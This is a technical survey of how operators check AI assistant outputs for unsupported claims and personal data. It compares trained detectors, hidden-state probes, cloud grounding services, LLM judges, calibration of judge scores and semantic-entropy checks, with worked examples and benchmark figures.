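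A second set of examples came from real documents, from which the researchers removed one sentence at a time. They trained a 770-million-parameter model on about 14,000 synthetic examples and 21,000 from an older entailment collection. On ten human-labelled datasets, its average balanced accuracy (the mean of recall and specificity) was 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking all 13,000 test items cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. This result is evidence of how much good training data can help a small model, but not of how MiniCheck compares with current judges, because GPT-4 is now an old model.

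MiniCheck checks each sentence alone, without the context needed to tell what "it" refers to in "It was released in 1997". It also assumes that a single document supports the whole sentence, so it may reject a true sentence that combines facts from two documents. It does not show which part of a sentence is wrong. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) addresses that last problem by checking each name, number and noun phrase separately.

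### Reading the hidden states of another model

As a language model reads a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. A probe is a simple classifier that takes hidden states as input. Earlier probes for unsupported text used the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer, so operators needed access to that model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI don't provide. They also needed a new probe whenever they changed models.

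Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, avoid this by using a separate model, the observer, which reads the finished exchange and writes nothing. They tried four openly available observers with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The method has four steps:

1. The observer reads the source, the question and the answer once.
2. The software takes the hidden states from a layer near the middle and averages them over the answer's tokens. This gives one list of 2,048 to 5,120 numbers. The source's tokens are left out because good and bad answers to the same question share the same source.
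3. The software rescales the numbers and compresses them to 512, keeping the combinations that vary most across the training answers.
4. Logistic regression turns the 512 numbers into a probability that the answer is unsupported, 1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**x** + *b*)), where **x** is the list of numbers and training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*.

The compression matters because there were only 15,090 training answers. Without it, the probe on the largest observer nearly memorized them, with an AUROC of 0.9995 in training and 0.801 on the test. Compression raised the test AUROC to 0.894. Stronger limits on the weights worked about as well, so the probe's complexity must be limited, but compression isn't the only way to do it.

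Rathmayr and colleagues compared their probes with the other two designs on the 2,700 RAGTruth answers. The F1 figures use a threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | AUROC | F1 | Milliseconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.663 | 57.7% | 131, on an older processor |
| LettuceDetect, larger version | 0.864 | 79.2% | 81 |
| Probe, observer with 3 billion parameters | 0.879 | 73.8% | 60 |
| Probe, observer with 14 billion parameters | 0.894 | 76.3% | 198 |
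| The 14-billion probe averaged with LettuceDetect | 0.924 | 82.0% | 279, one after the other |

MiniCheck's AUROC is only slightly higher than the value matcher's 0.640. But comparing it with LettuceDetect and the probes puts it at a disadvantage, because they were trained on answers from RAGTruth's training set and MiniCheck was not.

The probes rank answers better than LettuceDetect but have a lower F1 at the default threshold. Averaging the probe and LettuceDetect scores beats either alone, which suggests they make different mistakes. The probe helps most on summaries, where its AUROC was 0.838 and LettuceDetect's was 0.746. Rathmayr and colleagues chose the averaging weights using the test answers. Equal weights would have given almost the same AUROC but an F1 of 80.4%.

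When Rathmayr and colleagues prompted the same observer models to judge whether any part of the answer was unsupported, the written replies had AUROCs of only 0.418 to 0.728. The hidden states evidently contain information that the replies do not. However, the researchers used a single untuned prompt, and better prompts or larger judges can do much better. In Răduță and colleagues' experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached an AUROC of 0.846 on the same answers.

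The probe worked about as well on answers from models left out of its training data. RAGTruth contains answers from six models, and when Rathmayr and colleagues removed one model's answers from the training data, the probe's AUROC on that model changed by no more than about 0.02. All six models date from 2023, so the experiment doesn't test how the probe would handle answers from current models, whose errors may be subtler.

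The default threshold also works less well for assistants that rarely make unsupported claims, so their operators would have to choose a new one. Only about 10% of the GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 answers contained such claims, and the largest probe's F1 on the two models' answers fell to about 40%. Averaging its output with LettuceDetect's raised F1 to between 56% and 58%.

### Small detectors compared with judges

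Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026) compared probes, encoders and judges on RAGTruth's three tasks using *SIRIN*, their toolkit for running all three kinds of detector on the same data. The probes read the hidden states of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The same model also served as a judge, both before and after training on the task. The table gives AUROC, with F1 in brackets.

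| Detector | Answers to questions | Summaries | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen3-4B | 0.869 (61%) | 0.828 (57%) | 0.853 (84%) |
| ModernBERT encoder, trained | 0.802 (49%) | 0.622 (28%) | 0.796 (83%) |
| DeBERTa encoder, trained | 0.816 (51%) | 0.630 (14%) | 0.490 (78%) |
| Qwen3-4B judge, untrained | 0.761 (44%) | 0.642 (41%) | 0.790 (75%) |
| Qwen3-4B judge, trained | 0.935 (71%) | 0.918 (72%) | 0.934 (91%) |
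| GPT-5.4-mini judge, untrained | 0.888 (60%) | 0.820 (57%) | 0.868 (86%) |

The trained Qwen3-4B judge was best on every task, well ahead of GPT-5.4-mini. Training raised its AUROC on summaries from 0.642 to 0.918, perhaps the strongest evidence in the table for specialized training. The probe did about as well as GPT-5.4-mini on summaries and slightly worse on the other tasks.

DeBERTa's F1 of 78% on descriptions is only what flagging every one would give, and its AUROC there was no better than guessing.

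Encoders may still be suitable despite the poor results Parchiev and colleagues found. LettuceDetect uses the same ModernBERT model, yet its AUROC on summaries was 0.746 in the test by Rathmayr and colleagues. The gap may come from differences in training, such as Parchiev and colleagues' choice to train only a small set of added weights.

Parchiev and colleagues also tested whether a detector improves an assistant's answers. They attached a probe to an assistant that answers from stored memories of past conversations, and withheld the 20% of answers with the worst scores. The accuracy of the remaining answers rose from 62.4% to 71.7%. If all the withheld answers had been wrong, it would have risen to 78.0%. With two other memory systems, the same kind of probe changed accuracy from 37.8% to 39.8% and from 50.2% to 50.0%. Withholding unsupported answers improves accuracy only if those answers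 are also wrong. If a memory system retrieves the wrong notes, an answer can be supported by them but false.

The success of the trained Qwen3-4B judge suggests trying detectors somewhat larger than an encoder but much smaller than a general judge. In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to write out the unsupported passages of an answer and name the type of each error. For nearly half of the training data, they took correct answers and inserted small errors into about half of them, so they knew exactly where each error was. The model's F1 for whole RAGTruth answers was 81.8%, and it also handles computer code, on which the original LettuceDetect does poorly.

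An operator can run a small detector on every response and use a larger one only for doubtful cases. *Reading Decisions Before Spans* (2026) describes a test of this on 1,110 responses. A detector with 2 billion parameters had an F1 of 94.5% and took 47.5 seconds in total, while a smaller encoder had an F1 of 85.0% and took 23.1 seconds. Running the encoder on everything and sending 216 uncertain responses to the larger detector gave an F1 of 91.0% in 31.6 seconds. Sending 250 responses chosen without regard to the encoder's uncertainty gave an F1 of only 86.8%.

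### Grounding checks as a cloud service

Operators who don't want to run a detector themselves can rent one from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The companies document the detectors' inputs and outputs, but not the models' design or error rates.

| | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest source | 100,000 characters | 55,000 characters | 200 passages of 10,000 characters each |
| Longest answer | 5,000 characters | 7,500 characters | 4,096 words and periods |
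| Result | Scores for grounding and relevance | Grounded or ungrounded | Support score and citations |

AWS suggests starting with a threshold of 0.7 for both scores when using Bedrock's Standard setting for conversations. The Classic setting, which is the default, supports only English, French and Spanish and is not meant for conversation, so a company that adds the check to a chatbot without changing the setting is not using it as intended. The two settings can score the same answer differently, and AWS advises customers to retest their thresholds after switching.

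Microsoft's service takes the answer, the sources and, for question answering, the user's question. The operator chooses a medical or generic version and specifies whether the text is a summary or an answer to a question. According to Microsoft's *Quickstart*, the result includes the percentage of the text that is ungrounded. A slower mode adds an explanation, but the operator has to supply its own language model. Microsoft recommends the faster mode for live use. According to Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, the service supports only English, questions of at least three words and up to 50 requests per second.

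Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* is the most explicit about its unit of judgment. It defines each sentence as one claim and counts a partly supported sentence as ungrounded. The service skips sentences such as "Here is what I found." and cites the supporting passages for the rest. A citation threshold, 0.6 by default, sets how strong the support must be. Google promises a result in under 500 milliseconds.

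In one of Google's examples, an answer correctly names James Cameron as the director of *Titanic* but gives its stars as Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet. The sentence about the stars gets no citation because Pitt was not in the film, and the whole answer scores 0.54. The score approximates the share of supported claims, so a long answer with one false sentence in ten might score about 0.9 and pass a threshold of 0.7. An operator who wants to catch single errors should use the optional score for each sentence. LettuceDetect avoids this problem by flagging an answer if even one span is unsupported.

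### No check without a source

All of these detectors need a source, including MiniCheck, the probes and the cloud services. If an assistant says Einstein was born in 1900 without looking anything up, HaluGate has nothing to compare the date with and can only report the answer as unverified.

A detector can also raise a false alarm when the source doesn't contain the relevant fact. If the bank's software fetches the wrong fee schedule, even a well-functioning detector will flag the right fee as unsupported. To prevent this, the bank has to fix its search or use a checker that can find its own evidence.

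## The case for small trained detectors of personal data

A detector of personal data needs context, though not a source document. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) gives pairs of test sentences that share a number. One pair uses 668775937744 as digits from a customer's payment card and as the number of pen strokes in an artwork. Another uses 130596315 as a passport number and as the volume, in liters, of a lake on Mars. A pattern that matches only the digits treats both sentences in a pair the same way, so it gets one of them wrong.

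Engineers can add lists of nearby words, as Presidio does, but those lists also mislead. For example, the "license renewal reference" looks like a driver's license. Names are harder still because they have no format. A small model trained on labelled text can use the whole passage to decide what is personal data. OpenAI makes this argument for its Privacy Filter, which it says can better separate public information from information about private individuals.

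### Eight categories and 33 tags

OpenAI released Privacy Filter in April 2026 as a free download. The model has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million of them for any one token (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, 2026). It is small enough to run on a laptop or in a web browser, so an operator can check text for personal data without sending it to another company.

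The filter began as a text-generating model, in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it. OpenAI replaced the final layer with a classifier and let each token draw on the text on both sides. Each layer has a window of 257 tokens, made up of the token itself and 128 on either side. When an assistant streams its answer, the newest token has no later text to draw on yet.

Whether text falls into one of the model's eight categories depends on context. A phone number or address counts only if it belongs to a private person, and a date counts only if it identifies someone, as a date of birth does. A web address counts if it identifies a private person or is meant for a private audience. Usernames count as names if they identify someone, and card numbers count as account numbers. Secrets include passwords and access keys, but not placeholders such as a sample key in a manual.

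The model also has to mark where each item starts and ends. It tags the first token of an item as "begin", the last as "end" and any in between as "inside". A one-token item gets the tag "single". Four tags for each of eight categories make 32, and a "background" tag for everything else brings the total to 33.

### Picking the best path of tags

Privacy Filter gives each of the 33 tags a score for every token, then uses the Viterbi algorithm to find the valid sequence of tags with the highest total score. Choosing the highest-scoring tag for each token separately can produce an invalid sequence, such as one that marks the beginning of a name but not its end.

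Suppose the text is "Ana de Souza", each word is one token, and only the tags for a private person matter. The scores here are invented:

| Token | Background | Begin | Inside | End | Single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| de | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Souza | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The highest score for each token gives begin, background, end. This is not a valid sequence, because only "inside" or "end" can follow "begin". The algorithm works through the tokens in order and keeps only the best valid route to each tag:

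1. At "Ana", the text can start with background (2), begin (3) or single (1).
2. At "de", the best route to background has a total of 2 + 4 = 6. The only route to inside comes from begin and has a total of 3 + 2 = 5. The route from begin to end reaches 4, and no route to the other tags exceeds 2.
3. At "Souza", the best route to background reaches 6 + 2 = 8, the best to single reaches 7, and the best to end goes through inside and reaches 5 + 4 = 9. The text can't stop at begin or inside, because the name would be unfinished.
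4. The highest total is 9. Tracing that route backward gives begin, inside, end, so the filter marks the whole name.

Among the routes that could end after two tokens, background led 6 to 4, so a streaming filter that had to decide then would have let "Ana de" through.

The operator can change the balance between misses and false alarms by adding a bias to individual transitions. Software Mansion's *Interface*, which documents a library for running the filter, lists six: staying in background, leaving background to start an item, continuing an item, ending an item, returning to background, and going straight from one item to the next. A positive bias makes a transition more likely, and a negative bias makes it less likely.

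The example above used no bias. Tagging all three words as background involves two transitions from background to background, so a bias of +1 on that transition raises the total from 8 to 10. This beats the 9 for the name, and the filter misses Ana de Souza. Now suppose that the harmless phrase "Rose Garden Café" has a total of 9 as background and 8 as a name:

| Bias on staying in background | "Ana de Souza": background, name | "Rose Garden Café": background, name |
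|---|---|---|
| +1 | 10, 9: missed | 11, 8: left alone |
| 0 | 8, 9: marked | 9, 8: left alone |
| −1 | 6, 9: marked | 7, 8: wrongly marked |

A higher bias favors precision over recall. In OpenAI's *privacy-filter* repository, the bias settings are in a 372-byte file separate from the model's 2.8 gigabytes of weights, so an operator can adjust this balance without retraining the model.

This cannot fix everything. *Benchmarking OpenAI's Privacy Filter* (2026), a blog post from Tonic.ai, describes a test of 30 bias settings on four short texts containing 15 items of personal data. The most aggressive settings found 14 of the 15, but they multiplied the number of flags by five and marked words such as "our" and "please" as people. Tonic.ai sells a competing product and the test was tiny, but one would expect this result when the underlying scores for names and ordinary words overlap.

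### How much the filter depends on clues

De Bourcy and colleagues tested how much the filter relies on context. They used about 1,200 short English examples in each of three forms: a value alone ("442 222 47571"), a value followed by a clue ("442 222 47571 is my home landline number"), and a clue followed by a value. The table gives recall.

| Category | Value alone | Clue after | Clue before |
|---|---|---|---|
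| Private email | 96.2% | 97.4% | 100% |
| Private person | 88.5% | 95.5% | 99.4% |
| Private URL | 83.5% | 87.2% | 94.2% |
| Account number | 79.7% | 91.6% | 100% |
| Secret | 36.1% | 41.6% | 70.8% |
| Private phone | 31.8% | 57.4% | 91.9% |
| Private date | 22.0% | 49.6% | 89.4% |
| Private address | 21.4% | 36.8% | 41.4% |
| All | 58.4% | 70.5% | 86.3% |

Phone numbers and dates are the best evidence that the model uses context. Putting a clue before the value nearly tripled recall for phone numbers and quadrupled it for dates. Overall precision also rose, from 81.6% to 95.1%, so the model was not simply flagging more text. Many of the misses on values without clues are understandable, since a person shown only "442 222 47571" couldn't tell whose number it was, or even that it was a phone number.

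The filter missed nearly six in ten private addresses, even when an unambiguous clue came before them. When it flagged something as an address, it was right 98.9% of the time, so an operator could probably accept a lower threshold for that category. Clues also help the filter much less when they come after the personal data, although its window covers text in both directions.

The 86.3% figure is uncertain because the same model card also lists a recall of 95.6% for English, in a separate comparison of languages, on what appear to be the same 1,181 examples. The card includes no explanation of the difference.

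In that comparison, recall for the other languages ranged from 71.5% for Turkish to 82.1% for Korean, even with the clue first. Korean also had the lowest precision of these languages, at 65.1%. On another synthetic collection, recall ranged from 80.1% for Hausa to 93.1% for Portuguese. An operator with customers in several countries would therefore need to measure each language separately.

### Disguised values and distant definitions

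Unusual formatting also causes errors. When a phone number or other value had its digits written as words ("two six eight"), recall was 67.4% and precision 71.5%. This is still better than a pattern for digits, which would miss all of these values. Extra spaces inside a value reduced recall to 63.1%.

Some disguises mainly cause false alarms. The filter found 69.4% of values spelled in the phonetic alphabet, but its precision fell to 27.3%, partly because "Charlie" and "Oscar" are also names. When line breaks split a LinkedIn address into pieces, the filter labeled "marissa" and "carter-1987" as people instead of labeling the whole address as a web address.

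Misleading context can also cause a model to miss personal data that a pattern would catch. De Bourcy and colleagues wrote 178 examples with false descriptions, such as an email address introduced as the title of a painting. Recall on these was 68.7%. A pattern for email addresses would flag the address regardless of the description.

The hardest cases are those where a value's meaning depends on something much earlier in the conversation. In one example, a user explains that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number, and much later writes, "As mentioned earlier, 'marigold' is 7281-0543-98217." Recall fell as the distance between the two statements grew. De Bourcy and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few such cases.

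The window probably matters too. Each of the model's eight layers can carry information one window further, so if every layer uses the same window, information can travel at most 8 × 128 = 1,024 tokens. A definition 5,000 tokens earlier then could not affect how Privacy Filter labels the number, even though the model accepts up to 128,000 tokens at once.

### From redacting documents to checking answers

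The model card rules out treating the filter as a guarantee of anonymity, legal compliance or safety, using it to settle legal questions, and using it to replace a policy review where the stakes are high. De Bourcy and colleagues consider it misuse to assume that unmarked text is safe to release, or to rely on the default settings without testing them on the text in question. They recommend keeping human review for sensitive work such as medicine, law and finance.

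The filter is mostly intended for redaction, such as removing personal data from logs, support transcripts and training data. Filtering an assistant's answers is a different task, for several reasons.

An assistant's answer may lack the context a detector needs to recognize personal data. If a user asks for a doctor's home phone number, the assistant may reply with the number alone, and Privacy Filter found only 32% of phone numbers presented that way. An operator could include the user's question in the text to be checked, but would need to test whether that helps. It could also make detection worse, because the conversation can make a private number look public, as it did when Meta's assistant gave one out as a train company's helpline.

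False alarms also do more harm in an assistant's answers than in stored logs. Masking every date in a log may do little harm, but an answer may consist of a date. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports that dates caused 44.5% of Privacy Filter's false alarms in a test on 100 synthetic texts. In the OpenAI demonstration where it masked a launch date, the filter also masked a project file number as an account number.

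Finally, a user may need private information. A bank customer who asks for their own account number should receive it, but another customer should not. Privacy Filter labels the number but has no information about who is asking. Its categories are also fixed unless the operator trains it further.

*CAPID* (Ponomarenko, Abedini and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to decide which personal details in a user's message are needed to answer the question. For example, a warehouse supervisor with back pain, two children and a home in Springfield might ask how to feel less tired after long shifts. Only the job and the back pain matter to the answer. On 150 real Reddit posts, a trained model with 8 billion parameters judged relevance correctly for 80% of the details it had located, compared with 69% for GPT-4.1-mini. The trained model did considerably better, at 93%, on 200 synthetic examples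 like its training data. The system filters messages before they reach an assistant, but an output filter would have to make the same kind of judgment.

Retesting on assistant output is difficult. According to *SurrogateShield* (2026), no public collection of real user queries with labelled personal data exists, because publishing one would expose the people in it. Its evaluation instead uses 1,124 queries containing invented details. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) describes a partial solution: calibrating a detector's false positive rate on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations whose users agreed to research use. An operator could combine these approaches by counting false alarms on real answers and misses on answers with invented personal data added.

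Published comparisons still favor the trained model as a starting point. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) found that the trained model outperformed Presidio on every labelled dataset of personal data used to compare them.

### Personal data in reasoning traces

Some assistants show users the reasoning they write before an answer, or store it in logs. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, 2026) measured how often personal data from a prompt reappeared in the reasoning or the answer, and tested whether four kinds of filter, which the paper calls gatekeepers, could catch it.

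Researchers gave six models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, an invented personal detail and then asked for it back. They ran 100 trials per model for each of 11 types of data and counted every repetition as a leak, assuming the operator had forbidden it. The models repeated the detail 52% of the time when asked directly and 86% of the time when also asked for step-by-step reasoning. Credit card numbers leaked least, but Llama 3.3, which never repeated one when asked directly, did so in 91 of 100 trials with reasoning. Since the prompts explicitly requested the data, these figures don't show how often models would leak such data by accident.

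Ahrend and colleagues then ran the gatekeepers on the output with reasoning:

- Rules looked for features such as an @ sign or a run of 12 to 19 digits.
- A linear classifier used the frequencies of words and word pairs, with 2,220 training examples.
- GLiNER2, a model with 205 million parameters, searched for types of data described in words, such as "full name".
- A general language model acted as a judge. The researchers tried both OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus.

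Ahrend and colleagues also calculated a weighted F1, because an ordinary average would count a leaked job title as much as a leaked card number. Names, sex, job titles and company names have a weight of 1; birth dates, phone numbers, email addresses and two kinds of network address have a weight of 3; and credit card and US Social Security numbers have a weight of 9. The score is the sum of each type's F1 times its weight, divided by the total weight of 37. Credit card and Social Security numbers account for 18 of that 37, or almost half.

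| Gatekeeper | Average recall | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 41% | 63% |
| Linear classifier | 32% | 31% |
| GLiNER2 | 56% (96% in the detailed results) | 84% |
| Judge, o4-mini | 49% | 68% |
| Judge, Claude Opus | 85% | 74% |

Ahrend and colleagues conclude that GLiNER2 protects high-risk data best, while the Opus judge catches more leaks overall. The claim about overall leaks depends on GLiNER2's reported recall of 56%, which conflicts with the detailed counts, where GLiNER2 caught 5,536 of 5,697 leaks, or about 97%.

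The first half is also weaker than the table suggests. Because 86% of the outputs contained a leak, a gatekeeper that flagged everything would have had a weighted F1 of about 79%. GLiNER2 scored slightly lower on five of the six models. Its F1 scores on DeepSeek-R1 imply that it flagged nearly every output, including almost all of the 99 without the card number.

GLiNER2's result on o3 is much better evidence for small detectors. It caught all 39 leaked card and Social Security numbers and raised only about 4 false alarms on the 161 outputs without them. The Opus judge missed all 24 Social Security numbers. Results differ so much between models that an operator who changes the assistant should retest the filter.

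The rules caught all 251 leaked card numbers and all 544 email addresses with no false alarms, although the prompts contained no order or invoice numbers that could have triggered one. They caught none of the names because they had no pattern for them. They caught only 132 of 410 Social Security numbers because the pattern required hyphens. *REDACT* (2026) also reports that rule-based detectors are weak on its most sensitive categories.

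These results support using rules for data with a strict format and a trained model for the rest. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) describes a filter built this way. Its rules had an F1 of 100% for email addresses and 95.5% for bank cards on the paper's own test set. A model with about 145 to 209 million parameters handles the types that have no reliable pattern.

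## The case for general language models as checkers, with or without a source

Suppose the bank decides that its assistant must stop predicting interest rates. Engineers would have to collect and label examples of such predictions before they could train a small detector. If they use a general language model as a judge, they can write the rule into its prompt and test it the same day.

A judge can also explain its verdict. OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* documents a judge in Guardrails, the company's library of filters. If the operator asks for explanations, the judge lists the statements it verified and those it couldn't, and adds a sentence on what was wrong. That sentence may be mistaken, but an engineer can start from it when investigating a customer's complaint.

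The small detectors of unsupported claims all need a source, but a general model can search for evidence when nobody has supplied any. If there is nothing to search, the operator can ask the assistant the same question several times and have a model compare the answers.

### Editing the prompt instead of retraining

The clearest measurement of this flexibility comes from detecting personal data. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Model-agnostic PII detection with LLMs*, a reposted article by two Amazon researchers, describes a detector whose prompt defines 15 categories of personal data in one line each and lists things the model should not flag. The model returns the items it finds, and ordinary software looks up their positions in the text, because language models can't count characters reliably.

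The researchers tested eight general models and OpenAI's Privacy Filter on 49,365 records in eight languages. On common categories such as names and addresses, the general models' F1 scores ranged from 74.9% to 83.1%, and Privacy Filter's was 80.7%. An operator who needs only those categories would gain little from a general model.

The records also contained job titles, company names and cryptocurrency addresses, which the original prompt did not mention. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b had an F1 of 12.1% on these categories. After the researchers added definitions and a few examples to the prompt, F1 rose to 73.3% on these categories and slightly on the common ones. The gain is a little misleading, because the first score was low mainly because the model had not been told to look for these items. But 73% without retraining is still useful to a company that needs to detect its own kinds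 of customer number.

### Splitting the answer and testing each claim

Suppose the bank's assistant writes, "The account costs $10 a month, is free to open and has no minimum balance." A judge with access to the fee schedule can check this in three steps:

1. A model splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own: "The checking account costs $10 a month", "The checking account is free to open" and "The checking account has no minimum balance".
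2. The judge compares each claim with the fee schedule. The schedule gives the monthly fee and the free opening but doesn't mention a minimum balance, so the third claim fails.
3. Software combines the verdicts. Under a strict rule, one unsupported claim fails the whole answer. The operator could also mark only the third claim.

Splitting an answer into claims makes it harder for a judge to overlook one bad detail in a mostly correct answer. But under the strict rule, each extra claim is another chance for a false alarm, as is each extra check on a streamed answer. The splitting can also go wrong, for example if the model drops "for students" from a claim about a free account.

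*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared checking claims separately with judging the whole summary, using four human-labelled collections of summaries. GPT-4o had an average balanced accuracy of 73.0% when it checked claims separately, and 76.6% or 77.4% when it judged the whole summary, depending on the prompt. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did better with separate claims, at 67.8% compared with about 58%. The two methods used different prompts, so splitting summaries into claims may not explain all of either gap, but an operator with a strong judge can't assume that splitting will improve its accuracy.

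### Turning "yes" or "no" into a score

A threshold needs a number, and a judge's verdict is a word. Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software can use the probabilities of the two verdicts, adding up variants such as "Yes" and "yes":

score = *q*(yes) / (*q*(yes) + *q*(no))

If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.72 and "no" 0.08, with the other 0.20 spread over unrelated words, the score is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.9.

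A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the answer is acceptable only when the score is calibrated, so that about 90% of all answers with that score are acceptable. The formula doesn't guarantee this. It measures how strongly the model favors one word over another after a particular prompt.

In practice the scores often cluster at the extremes. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) describes an audit of 153 verdicts from two open models, Gemma and Qwen, in which the losing word had a median probability of about one in ten billion, a level of confidence that no judge's accuracy could justify. When nearly every score is close to 0 or 1, an operator who moves the threshold changes very few verdicts.

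Less extreme scores can also be wrong. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a test in which a judge compared 490 pairs of responses. In one group of pairs, the judge's token probabilities gave the first response a 69% chance of being better on average, but it was better in only 36% of the pairs. Across all groups, the average gap between the predicted and actual rates was 27 percentage points. Asking the judge to write a probability reduced the gap to 12 points.

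The score also depends on which token the software reads it from. If a judge begins with "Looking at the source" instead of a verdict, the formula still produces a number from the tiny probabilities "yes" and "no" had at that point. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, studied this with small open judges that chose the better of two responses. On 924 pairs, a judge did not begin with a verdict in at least one of the two orders. When they read the verdict from the first token anyway, swapping the responses reversed it on 90% of these pairs, nearly always because the reading favored whichever response came first. When the judge wrote out its answer, swapping reversed 48% of the verdicts.

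Measuring the verdict token's probability after the judge has finished reasoning doesn't solve the problem. The judge has already written its conclusion, and, as *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) points out, the verdict token merely transcribes it, so a probability near 1 is no evidence that the case was clear.

An uncalibrated score may still rank answers usefully. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) used the formula to find wrong answers to math problems, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.87 across three open models and two problem collections. A probe trained on the judge's internal activity found more of the errors when reviewers could check only 5% of the answers. But when the researchers tested the probe on the collection it wasn't trained on, with some changes in how the models ran, the untrained judge ranked answers better in five of six cases.

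Some scores are easy to fix with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of a score by a constant. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that this made a small trained judge almost perfectly calibrated. With the paper's constant of 1.75, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.78. The same constant would barely change the scores of a judge whose less likely answer has a probability of one in ten billion.

Operators can choose the threshold from labelled answers instead of interpreting the score. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proposes a version of this in which humans label a sample of answers and software finds a level of uncertainty above which the judge should give no verdict. The method guarantees, with high confidence, that the judge's error rate on the remaining answers stays below a limit the operator chose, such as 5%.

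The guarantee holds only if the labelled sample resembles the answers the judge will check later. Like accuracy, it also covers all errors together, so when bad answers are rare, a judge can meet the limit without catching any. An operator who cares about misses would need a separate limit for them.

### Adding labelled examples to the prompt

FaithBench is the hardest of the four collections that Tamber and colleagues used. It has 75 articles, each summarized by ten different models. Its creators chose articles on which existing detectors often disagreed. The best plain prompt reached a balanced accuracy of 68.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

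Tamber and colleagues then tried FaithJudge, in which the judge's prompt contains the summary to be checked and the other nine summaries of the same article. Human annotators have marked the unsupported passages in those nine, linked them to the relevant parts of the article and labelled how serious each one is. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Judge | Best plain prompt | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
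| o3-mini | 68.8% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9% | 60.8% |

With o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, FaithJudge caught 322 of 396 bad summaries (81% recall) and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 good ones (a 13% false positive rate). Adding more examples mostly raised recall and slightly increased false alarms. Combining several judges by majority vote did no better than o3-mini alone.

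These rates leave out 151 summaries that the annotators considered questionable or benign, although a deployed filter has to judge such cases too. Benign summaries contain a detail that is true but not in the article, and they resemble the "Out-Dependent" sentences of Ding and colleagues. FaithJudge flagged 34 of the 84 benign summaries.

The gains were smaller on RAGTruth, where balanced accuracy rose from 75.1% to 85.1% on descriptions of businesses and from 81.6% to 85.4% on answers to questions.

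FaithJudge's main limitation is that it needs labelled answers based on the same source. These answers probably help by showing the judge which details of that source other models got wrong. A bank whose assistant answers thousands of questions from one fee schedule could label a few dozen answers and reuse them until the fees change. A search engine that retrieves different pages for every question could not reuse its labels this way.

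### Asking again and measuring disagreement

Without a source, a judge can look for signs that the assistant was guessing. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method that generates several more answers to the same question and measures how much they contradict the first. A model should repeat a fact it has learned well, but its fabrications should vary between answers.

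But answers can also differ only in wording, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) therefore groups the answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Two answers go in the same group if a language model judges that each entails the other in the context of the question.

If *P*ᵢ is the probability of the *i*th meaning, the semantic entropy is

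SE = −Σ *P*ᵢ ln *P*ᵢ

The full method calculates each *P*ᵢ from the probabilities of the sampled answers. A simpler version uses the share of answers in each group, so it works even when those probabilities aren't available. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed similarly.

One of their examples is a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The correct answer is a mutated protein called KRAS G12C, but the model sometimes answers G12D. Suppose ten attempts produce three meanings:

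| Meaning | Answers | *P* | −*P* ln *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| EGFR, another protein | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 0.90 |

The semantic entropy is 0.90. For ten answers, it can range from 0, when all have the same meaning, to ln 10 (about 2.30), when all have different meanings. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer.

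But the score applies to the question, not to the answer the user would have seen. Six of the ten attempts were right, so the filter may well have blocked a correct answer.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six models, all now old, and five sets of questions, with ten attempts per question and no source. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which ignores meaning, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activity.

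Some errors came from how the software grouped answers by meaning. When a model gave a launch date as "1998" in one attempt and "1 October 1998" in others, the software treated these as different meanings, which made the entropy too high.

Long answers need another step, because a second biography of the same person may cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split a biography into claims and, for each claim, had a model write questions that the claim would answer. They then asked the assistant each question three more times and calculated the entropy of those answers together with the original claim.

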